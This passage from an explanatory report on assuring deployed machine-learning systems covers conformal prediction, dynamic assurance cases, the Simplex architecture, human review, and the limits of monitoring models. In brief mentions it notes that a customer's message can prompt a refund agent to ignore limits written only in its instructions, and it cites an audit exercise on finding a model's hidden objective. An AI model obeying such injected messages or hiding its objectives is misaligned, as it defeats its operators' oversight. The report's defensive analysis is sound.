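#### A bad week

A low long-run average error can hide several days of consecutive misses. Suppose the grid operator's forecasts are so accurate that 900 hourly sets in a row succeed. The working rate climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the sets become extremely narrow. If the weather then changes, the next 112 sets can all miss before the method has widened them enough to guarantee a success. The operator would go nearly five days without a correct set, yet the average error over the whole period would be only 11.1%.

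*Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) makes the same point about long-run guarantees in general. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) add in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a method can meet the long-run average without using the data, for example by including every possible value nine times out of ten and no value the tenth time. An operator therefore has to monitor how wide the prediction sets are as well as how often they miss the true value.

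Enforcing the average too strictly also does some harm. Over 10,000 independent cases, a perfect method with exactly a 10% chance of missing each time would average 1,000 misses with a standard deviation of 30, so it would exceed 1,011 misses about a third of the time. Adaptive conformal inference never exceeds that number, because it widens the sets after bad luck as well as after drift.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when this becomes a problem. Suppose an operator requires the average error to be within a multiple of 1/T^β of the target, where a larger β is stricter. Up to β = 1/2, a suitable method can meet the requirement and still match ordinary conformal inference on stable data, in order of magnitude. Above 1/2, the number of times it must depart from the ideal sets grows at least in proportion to T^β. Adaptive conformal inference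 with a constant step has β = 1. Gui and colleagues suggest using ordinary conformal sets and overriding them only when the long-run limit is at risk.

Liang and colleagues try to keep the error rate near its target at every moment, not only on average. Their method uses drift alarms to select the past cases that set the width. They prove that it does about as well as any method can, whether the data change suddenly or gradually. Their proof relies on the assumption that cases are independent, which is doubtful for electricity demand, where one hot hour usually follows another.

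#### A badly served group

The same average can also hide poor performance for one group of people. If a group makes up 5% of cases, and the sets miss 60% of that group's cases and 7.4% of the others, the overall error is 10%.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats a guarantee for each group as a separate, stronger requirement. One way to meet it is to keep a separate working rate for each group, so that the limit of 11 extra misses applies to every group. This is useful for a group with 500 cases, whose error rate can't exceed 12.2%, but less so for a group with 50, whose error rate could be as high as 32%.

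People also belong to several overlapping groups, such as those defined by age, region and income. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes that a well-known method with exact guarantees for separate groups does not handle overlapping ones. It also cites proofs that no method can guarantee the target rate for every possible input without assumptions about the data, so somebody has to choose which groups to protect.

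#### Late outcomes

Gibbs and Candès assumed that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, and named delay as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies the case where each outcome arrives τ steps after the prediction. With a delay of five steps, the first outcome affects only the sixth prediction, the second affects the seventh, and so on. This is equivalent to five separate sequences, each with a fifth of the data. In the example above, the bound becomes 0.0091 × τ, so a delay of 45 steps raises it to 0.41, which is useless for a 10% target.

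*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) proves that the bound is much tighter if all outcomes adjust one shared threshold as they arrive. If the errors lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is 0.01, a 45-step delay gives a bound of 0.0146 over 10,000 cases. But the bank's delay covers 45 million payments, so even after a year the same formula allows a deviation of 12 percentage points, which is more than the 10% target. These are worst-case limits, and actual performance may be much better.

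A shared threshold can also overshoot. If the sets are too narrow and the bank widens them, outcomes from the narrow sets keep arriving for another 45 days, and the method keeps widening the sets in response.

How much a delay matters depends on how long the past stays relevant. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the "memory" of the errors, the time over which one error helps to predict later ones. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, errors 40 steps apart have a correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.67 if successive errors have a correlation of 0.99. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory explained performance well for errors of this kind, but less well when the errors' spread changed over time or the process switched between regimes. If thieves changed tactics every three weeks, a bank learning from disputes would learn mainly about tactics the thieves had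 already dropped.

Some outcomes are never learned because nobody has time to follow up the cases. Wang and Simeone's method follows a random selection of cases and gives each more weight, much as the bank counts each randomly released payment as 100. They show that an operator can follow far fewer cases at once than are awaiting outcomes and still approach the target at the same rate.

### Keeping the assurance case current

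An assurance case written before launch describes the conditions its authors expected. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases to keep the argument in such a case valid throughout a system's life, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). The operator identifies where the argument is uncertain, collects data on those points while the system runs, and revises its confidence in the claims.

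*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes later work by Denney and colleagues that does this with Bayesian probability. Suppose the bank's initial evidence is equivalent to a test in which its model missed 80 of 400 frauds. The bank is then about 99% confident that the model misses fewer than 25% of frauds. If the model misses 500 of the next 2,000, exactly 25%, that confidence falls to about 83%, whereas a simple alarm set to sound above 25% would not go off.

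The calculation assumes that the old test is evidence about today's frauds. If the thieves have changed tactics, that assumption is wrong, and the 83% confidence is too high.

Engineers can update an assurance case without updating the model. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering robots and other safety-critical systems, lets them choose which parts of the case to connect to live data. Software then checks whether those parts still hold and reports the result, but does not take control of the system.

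#### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that tests a specific claim or assumption in the assurance case. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires such indicators. Unlike an ordinary performance figure, such as 78% recall, an indicator has a limit and a link to the argument, so a breach of the limit shows which claim is no longer supported.

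*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses an aviation example to connect such measurements to the engineers' estimates of risk. It also defines when the measurements are consistent with the argument. Without that check, a team could collect hundreds of figures and still leave an important assumption unmeasured.

#### A three-level case for the fraud model

The invented bank's top claim could be that, for the next twelve months, whichever version is running will block at least 75% of frauds and at most 1.5% of honest payments. Three claims support it, and each depends on evidence or assumptions that the bank can measure.

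| Supporting claim | Evidence or assumption | Indicator | Breached when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recent versions met both limits | A1. Error rates on payments with known outcomes | Lower bounds on frauds missed and honest payments blocked | Above 25% or 1.5% |
| | A2. Nearly all disputes arrive within 45 days | Share that arrive later | Above 5% |
| B. Today's payments resemble those in the test | B1. The features have correct values | Share of hourly payment counts that are zero | Outside 85% to 95% |
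| | B2. The mix of payments is similar | Population stability index for amounts | Above 0.25 |
| C. Only tested versions make decisions | C1. Every version passed the acceptance test | Payments scored by a version without a recorded pass | Any |
| | C2. The bank can restore the old version within an hour | Time taken in the latest monthly drill | Over an hour |

The top claim needs all of A, B and C. If every hourly count becomes zero, the bank breaches the indicator for B1, so claim B is no longer supported, and neither is the top claim. Claim A still holds, because it concerns payments from at least 45 days ago, and measured recall is still 80%. A manager who looked only at recall would see nothing wrong. Staff can also tell from the breach that they should check the data feed.

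An indicator on an assumption can matter even when performance appears to improve. Suppose investigators confirm the 1,600 blocked frauds by phone, but a quarter of the 400 missed ones are now disputed after day 45. The bank counts only 300 missed frauds, so its measured recall rises to 84%. But the late disputes breach the indicator for A2, so claim A fails.

A breach means that the bank no longer has a sound argument for the top claim, although the claim may still be true. The bank should then respond as it has planned. Indicators test only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. If thieves begin to imitate honest customers, every indicator in the table can stay within its limits until the disputes arrive.

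#### DNV's position

DNV (2026) applies the same thinking to heavy industry. Its paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, announced in March, argues that one-time assurance is insufficient because AI does not behave as a fixed, predictable component. The paper calls for real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence, and repeated assessment of risks and requirements. A certificate could therefore be only part of the evidence.

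DNV also wants assurance to cover the whole system, including people, equipment and surroundings. The Cloudflare outage supports this approach, since the model had not changed. To keep the task manageable, DNV would divide the system into parts, assess the risks at each level, and link every claim to its evidence.

DNV sells assurance, and it earns more from a customer that needs it continuously than from one that needs it once. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and engineers without the same interest have made similar ones. But in its announcement, DNV relies on principles and its experience in shipping and energy, and gives no measurements of whether continuous assurance prevents more failures than periodic review.

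### Whether operators can keep it up

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent account of the practical obstacles. This report from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It lists 33, 26 and 157 workshop attendees, or 216 in total, but elsewhere gives the total as over 250. The report focuses on generative AI, but most of the obstacles also affect the fraud model.

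| Obstacle | What Rao and colleagues report | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable | Evidence for claim A is at least 45 days old |
| Baselines | Teams are unsure what starting performance and limits to use | Nobody can justify when an indicator is breached |
| Fragmented logs | Parts of a distributed system keep separate records | Staff cannot match a payment to its features and model version |
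| Cost | Monitoring takes computing power, staff time and scarce expertise | The bank measures what is cheap, not what the argument needs |
| Incentives | Competition favours speed, and few firms gain by reporting incidents | Managers put off work on the case |
| Information sharing | Reporting routes are unclear, and firms keep relevant facts private | Other banks never hear about a supplier's fault |

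The bank could solve some of these problems itself. It can set baselines from its years of fraud records, and it can require every program to log the payment, the features and the model version under one reference number. It can also learn outcomes sooner by paying people to phone cardholders. Incentives and information sharing are harder, because a bank that reports its faults may lose customers to one that doesn't.

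The refund agent would be harder to monitor. Two employees may disagree about the right refund, so the shop has no agreed outcome to measure against. Rao and colleagues also note that an agent may give different results when given the same task twice, which makes a baseline less certain.

A dynamic assurance case depends on keeping documentation up to date as the system changes. One workshop attendee asked how to do this, and others described suppliers releasing new features faster than organisations could plan to monitor them. Software can recalculate an indicator every minute, but a person still has to notice when a new feature needs a new claim.

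Another attendee asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the detection of drift. A model that retrains every night may adapt to a gradual change before it triggers an alarm. That is desirable if the model stays accurate, but it is another reason to hold every version to a fixed standard, such as the 75% in the bank's top claim.

The evidence from NIST is qualitative. Rao and colleagues sorted remarks from workshop notes and passages from papers into categories, so their report shows which obstacles practitioners face but not how often those obstacles make monitoring fail. They also did not test whether any organisation had kept a dynamic assurance case accurate for years.

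### Who outside the operator can see the evidence

Under continuous assurance, the operator usually chooses the indicators, sets the limits, collects the data and decides whether a breach has occurred. If it tells a regulator only that there were no breaches, the regulator has to take its word for it. Assurance requires evidence that others can check, so a dashboard only the operator can see does not provide assurance. One attendee at the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures.

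Outside testing does not yet fill this gap. Attendees said third-party evaluations are often one-off, and Rao and colleagues list ongoing outside testing as an open question. Access also affects what outsiders can find. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

Operators can have good reasons for withholding data. Activity logs may contain personal information that the law forbids operators to share, and contracts with customers may also forbid sharing the logs. Sometimes the operator can't see the evidence either. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may not know when the supplier changes it, and the supplier may not know what the bank uses it for.

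These reasons do not apply equally to all evidence. A supervisor could receive the invented bank's daily counts of payments, blocks and confirmed frauds, along with its version numbers and limits, without any customer's data. Giving the limits to a supervisor would not help thieves, as publishing them might. An outside auditor could also randomly choose which blocked payments the bank releases, so that the bank could not pick easy ones. The bank should file its limits with the supervisor before the results arrive. Otherwise, it could respond to a miss rate of 27% by raising the limit from 25% to 28% and still report no breaches.

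## The case for limiting what the system may decide

Approval, monitoring and updating are meant to make wrong decisions rarer or end a run of them sooner, but none guarantees that the next decision will be right. Supporters of limits therefore estimate how much harm a wrong decision could do, and restrict the system until that harm would be tolerable.

Suppose the shop's payment software rejects any refund above $100 from its refund agent and caps the agent's total refunds at $5,000 a day. Even if a thief gains complete control of the agent, the shop loses at most $5,000 a day in refunds. Unlike a test result, that figure doesn't depend on tomorrow's messages resembling last year's. The limits have to be in the payment software, because if they are only in the agent's instructions, a customer's message may get the agent to ignore them. The $100 limit also means that an honest customer who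 is owed $150 has to wait for an employee.

A run-time limit like this one checks each decision automatically. An organisation can also have people review decisions, or bar models from making some decisions.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design for run-time limits, called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe, runs the system in normal conditions. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module checks the complex controller's output and switches to the safety controller if that output could lead to danger. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module can switch back once the system is safe and stable again.

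The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the system is still in a recoverable state, before anything has gone wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint. Only some admissible states are recoverable, meaning that the safety controller can keep the system safe from there indefinitely.

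#### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle, and its safety controller simply brakes. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The car needs

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

= 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The module must therefore switch by the time the car is 50 metres from the obstacle. At 30 metres the car's state is still admissible because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

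In practice, the module needs a margin because the car keeps moving between checks. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the module has to switch at about 53.4 metres.

| Speed | Deceleration | Time between checks | Switch by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | None | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 53.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | None | 90 m |
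| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | None | 105 m |

If the rule assumes a dry road but the road is wet, a car that starts the procedure 50 metres from an obstacle hits it at about 14 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the world, which can become false just as a model's training data can become outdated. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but the car would then brake for obstacles 90 metres away that it could easily have driven around.

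According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the main difficulty is that a safe switching rule is only as good as the engineers' description of the recoverable states. One formula is enough to describe them for a car on a straight road, but an aircraft has many more variables. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks proposed commands during operation, so engineers don't have to verify the safety controller in advance. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

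#### When the limit fails too

The Simplex architecture protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee is lost if an operating system crash also stops the safety controller or decision module.

A limit can also rely on the same bad data as the model. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version of Simplex for drones in which both controllers receive the same sensor readings. If the car's only distance sensor reads 80 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away, the decision module does not switch controllers. On the 737 MAX, the faulty reading set off a rule that pushed the nose down. If the invented bank limited each card to ten payments an hour and the hourly count got stuck at zero, the limit would never apply.

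### Trading limits and market halts

Financial firms can limit their losses by capping the value of the shares a program may hold or order. Since 2011, American rules have required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders exceeding pre-set credit and capital thresholds. The best-known failure to have such controls was at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares.

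According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a flag that activated that code. The old code should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but it didn't, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and never retested the rest.

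When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The company lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several controls that might have helped:

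| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up | Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts and did not display the limits, and its figures ran late when trading was heavy |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that customers had placed before the opening for the opening auction |
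| 97 automatic emails before the opening that named the faulty function | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate they would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second. If the limit had blocked further orders, and Knight had lost the same seven cents per dollar, the error would have cost about $140,000, plus losses on orders already on their way. Knight could have built such a block, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

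Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying most of the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The router followed fixed rules, but a position limit would work equally well on a model that retrains every night, because the limit does not depend on why the orders are wrong.

Exchanges also have their own limits, called circuit breakers. American exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. In the Flash Crash, a much shorter halt in futures trading interrupted the fall. A halt gives people time to check whether prices reflect real news, but it also stops investors who urgently need to sell. Traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being stuck with their shares. Knight's error probably would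 not have triggered an index-wide halt, because it affected 154 stocks and involved both buying and selling.

### Decisions that are hard to bound

Distance and money are easy to limit because a program can measure them before it acts and usually has a safe alternative. A car can brake, and a broker can stop trading. Some medical decisions are similar. An insulin pump can have a maximum hourly dose, whatever its model recommends.

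A diagnosis has no such quantity to measure. A useful limit on a sepsis model would prevent it from missing a patient who has sepsis, but enforcing that limit would require knowing who has sepsis, which is what the model is meant to determine. There is no safe default either, because treating everyone would give many people antibiotics they do not need, and treating nobody would let some patients die.

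Welfare benefits pose a different problem, because stopping a payment can leave a family unable to pay rent. Suppose an office normally suspends 50 claims a week that a model has flagged, and caps suspensions at 100. If a fault makes the model flag 5,000 claims, the cap protects 4,900 people, but the other 100 may each lose their whole income.

The office could instead let the model approve claims but not refuse or suspend them. A wrong approval then costs the office money, and the office can cap that loss. A person decides every claim that might be refused or suspended, so how well this protects claimants depends on how well that person reviews the claims.

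### Human review

#### People who follow wrong advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research on how well people supervise automated advice. Much of it concerns automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine and do less checking of their own. They make omission errors when they fail to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Studies have found that experts as well as novices make both kinds of error, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

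Explaining the advice does not reliably help. In some experiments Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Outside the laboratory, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were.

People also reject good advice. American judges often override a risk score that favours releasing a defendant, which has increased detention. Green concludes that people are generally bad at judging when to follow an algorithm and when to override it. He does not combine the studies into one estimate of how often reviewers follow wrong advice, and the rate probably varies a lot between tasks. He also acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They take the calls themselves,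 so they have information besides the score.

#### Skill after routine use

Reviewers may also get worse at working without the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

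In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign examinations at random, so the fall could also reflect a different mix of patients, a seasonal effect or an existing trend.

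A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
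|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial was not very precise. For experienced doctors, its 95% confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be of little help to an organisation whose model fails without warning, because its staff would have to take over immediately, while still used to having help. The organisation could prepare them by having everyone handle some cases without the model each week.

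#### Green's criticism and the replies

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, others require officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

Green also argues that human oversight can make matters worse. An agency may adopt a poor algorithm because it expects staff to correct its mistakes, then blame those staff when they don't. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic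 approval.

One reply is that reviewers often can't do their job because agencies give them too many cases, too little time and only the data the model already used. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations on benefit claims, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers have 50 hours in total to check them. They can spend three minutes on every case, or half an hour on each of the 100 most doubtful ones, which include 30 of the errors. The catch rates below are invented.

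| | All 1,000 cases | 100 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Right recommendations overturned (2%) | 19 of 950 | About 1 of 70 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 54 | About 27 |

Reviewing everything leaves more wrong decisions than not reviewing at all, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If reviewers overturn 2% of the right ones, they have to correct more than 38% of the wrong ones before the review does any good. (This treats all errors as equally bad, and an office may reasonably accept several wrong approvals to prevent one wrong refusal.)

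The second approach works only if someone can identify the doubtful cases. A model fed with faulty data may assign high confidence to a wrong decision, so the office should also review some cases at random. Reviewers also need independent information. For example, a bank investigator who phones the cardholder can discover that the hourly payment count is wrong, which rereading the model's inputs would not reveal.

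These replies are plausible, but they do not refute Green, because agencies would still have to test the kind of oversight they describe. An office could test it by secretly adding known errors to reviewers' work, as the bank can insert faults to test its monitors.

#### The law on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

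Under EU law, a recommendation can count as a decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". A nominal human decision at the end is therefore not always enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that a company could call automation necessary simply because it had designed its service that way (interview with Vorniceanu, 2026, in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). The change is not yet law. EU governments have agreed on their negotiating position, but talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree on theirs, according to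 The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The United Kingdom has already changed its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

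The British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, but does not define "meaningful", though ministers can define it by regulation for particular cases. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026. On any ordinary reading, the invented bank's 5,180 unreviewed blocks a day have no human involvement. It is less clear whether one blocked payment has a "significant" effect, but being unable to pay for anything for a week probably does.

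Green criticises the right to human intervention because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom will not know they can complain. He also notes that restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage organisations to add a person who approves everything.

### Not delegating

If neither run-time limits nor reviewers can contain the harm, the remaining option is to make the decision without a model. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) advises organisations to ask whether they should use AI in a given context before asking how to use it.

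*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general case. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and making a decision about them based on that prediction. Lending, bail and hiring models fit this definition. The invented fraud model mostly doesn't, because it estimates whether a payment is fraudulent now, not what a person will do later.

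They raise seven objections:

| Objection | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely |
| The data measure the wrong thing | A health model predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, but people with poor access to care cost less |
| The population differs from the training data | In some places that used an American bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detained too many people |
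| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Much of what determines a person's future has not happened yet |
| Models perform worse for some groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot effectively challenge decisions | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | Applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the job description |

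Wang and colleagues examined eight widely used or influential systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection in each of them. They argue that the objections are hard to fix without giving up what makes these systems attractive. A usable appeals process, for example, would need staff to explain and recheck decisions, which would reduce the savings from automation. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until developers justify them. At present, critics usually have to prove harm first.

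Sufficient justification can overcome the presumption. How much is required depends on how serious the consequences are, whether people can go elsewhere, and whether the decision gives someone an opportunity or imposes a burden. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs much less justification than a court that detains people.

For many of the 56 combinations of system and objection, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, and sometimes it comes from similar systems. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. They also chose the eight systems because their decisions have serious consequences, so the findings may not apply to less consequential systems.

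#### People also make mistakes

The main reply is that refusing to use a model leaves the decision to people, who are often inconsistent and biased. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an organisation that doesn't measure its human decisions may not know how bad they are. Green cites research in which algorithms predicted outcomes more accurately and consistently than public servants. Identifying seven flaws in a model doesn't show that it is worse than the people it would replace.

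Refusing AI could mean missing adenomas during colonoscopy. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't, a difference of one patient in every eight. The benefit was clear among experienced doctors but not among inexperienced ones, the opposite of the Norwegian result. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own doctors would gain as much.

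Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy and biased, but point out that there are alternatives besides machine learning. A simple formula that staff can work out by hand is often about as accurate as a machine-learning model, and is easier to explain and challenge. Where nobody can predict who will do well, they suggest a partial lottery. If 400 of 1,000 applicants for a research grant meet the minimum standard and there is money for 100, each of the 400 gets a one-in-four chance. But a lottery would be a poor way to set bail, because similar people should be treated alike.

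They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. That exception matters for the bank, whose 100 investigators can check only 1.6% of its payments by hand. By contrast, a benefits office that refuses 200 claims a week could have five full-time employees decide all of those claims without a model, at an hour each.

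## Whether monitoring can reveal harm before outcomes are known

The invented bank can't do without its fraud model, so it needs to find out quickly when the model gets worse. Disputes take 45 days to arrive, but the bank can see the model's inputs and scores immediately. If these can reveal harm, the bank can rely on monitoring for much of its assurance. Otherwise, someone has to find out the outcomes of some cases sooner, or the bank has to rely on limits and reviews.

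### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose the bank could be in either of two worlds. In the stable world, fraud looks as it did when the bank tested the model. In the harmful world, thieves have changed 1,000 frauds that the model would have blocked so that it now lets them through. Meanwhile, 1,000 honest payments have taken on the input values that those frauds used to have, and the frauds have taken on theirs, so every combination of input values is as common as before. P(x) is the same in both worlds, and only P(y | x) differs.

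| Per day | Stable world | Harmful world |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 11,580 | 11,580 |
| Frauds among them | 1,600 | 600 |
| Payments let through | 988,420 | 988,420 |
| Frauds among them | 400 | 1,400 |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |

An input monitor is a rule that turns a list of inputs into either an alarm or no alarm. Because the lists have the same distribution in both worlds, the chance of an alarm is also the same. If the bank limits false alarms to 5% in the stable world, the monitor will detect the harmful world at most 5% of the time. More data or a better statistical test does not help. Monitoring the model's scores does not help either, because the model computes them from the inputs.

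Such an exact match is unlikely. If honest customers had not changed their behaviour, blocks would have fallen by 1,000 a day, or 9%, and the bank might have noticed. But blocks also fall when thieves are less active, and the inputs alone may not show which explanation is right.

### Assumptions that rule out the harmful world

Some methods estimate a model's errors without new outcomes, but they all assume something about how the old outcomes relate to the new cases.

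If the bank assumes that P(y | x) is stable, it can use importance weighting, which gives old cases more weight if cases like them have become more common. Suppose 20,000 payments a day are rapid, meaning that they come from cards used several times in the past hour. The model misses 20 of the 1,500 frauds among these payments and 380 of the 500 among the rest. If the number of rapid payments halves and other payments take their place, the bank can calculate that there are now about 1,255 frauds a day and that the model misses 394 of them. It can lower its estimate of recall to 69% on the same day, without any new outcomes.

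The estimate is wrong if rapid payments are still happening but no longer show up as rapid in the data. Suppose the hourly payment count is stuck at zero for half the cards, and the model treats fraud on those cards like fraud among other payments. The bank records the same 10,000 rapid payments, but there are still 2,000 frauds a day and recall is 52%.

The bank could also assume that the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that 2% of payments with a score of 2% are frauds. It could then estimate the number of missed frauds by adding up the scores of the payments it lets through. But it can check calibration only against old outcomes. In the harmful world, the scores add up to the same total as before, so the estimate stays at 400 when the true number is 1,400.

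### Predicting the model's errors

Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this to adapt the Podkopaev–Ramdas test to systems where new outcomes aren't available. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. For example, if an image classifier does well in general but badly on men with blond hair, the error predictor only has to recognise men with blond hair.

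Error predictors are often too inaccurate to estimate the size of each error, so Amoukou and colleagues use theirs only to flag cases where the error is probably large. They choose the cut-off using old cases with known outcomes, so that no more than 20% of the flagged cases have small errors. Once the model is in use, they track the share of cases flagged and raise an alarm when it increases by more than chance would explain.

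The method limits false alarms as long as wrongly flagged cases are no more common than in the old data. Amoukou and colleagues say this condition may not hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The guarantee does not cover missed harm. In the harmful world, the predictor would flag the same payments as before, so the extra 1,000 missed frauds would not trigger an alarm.

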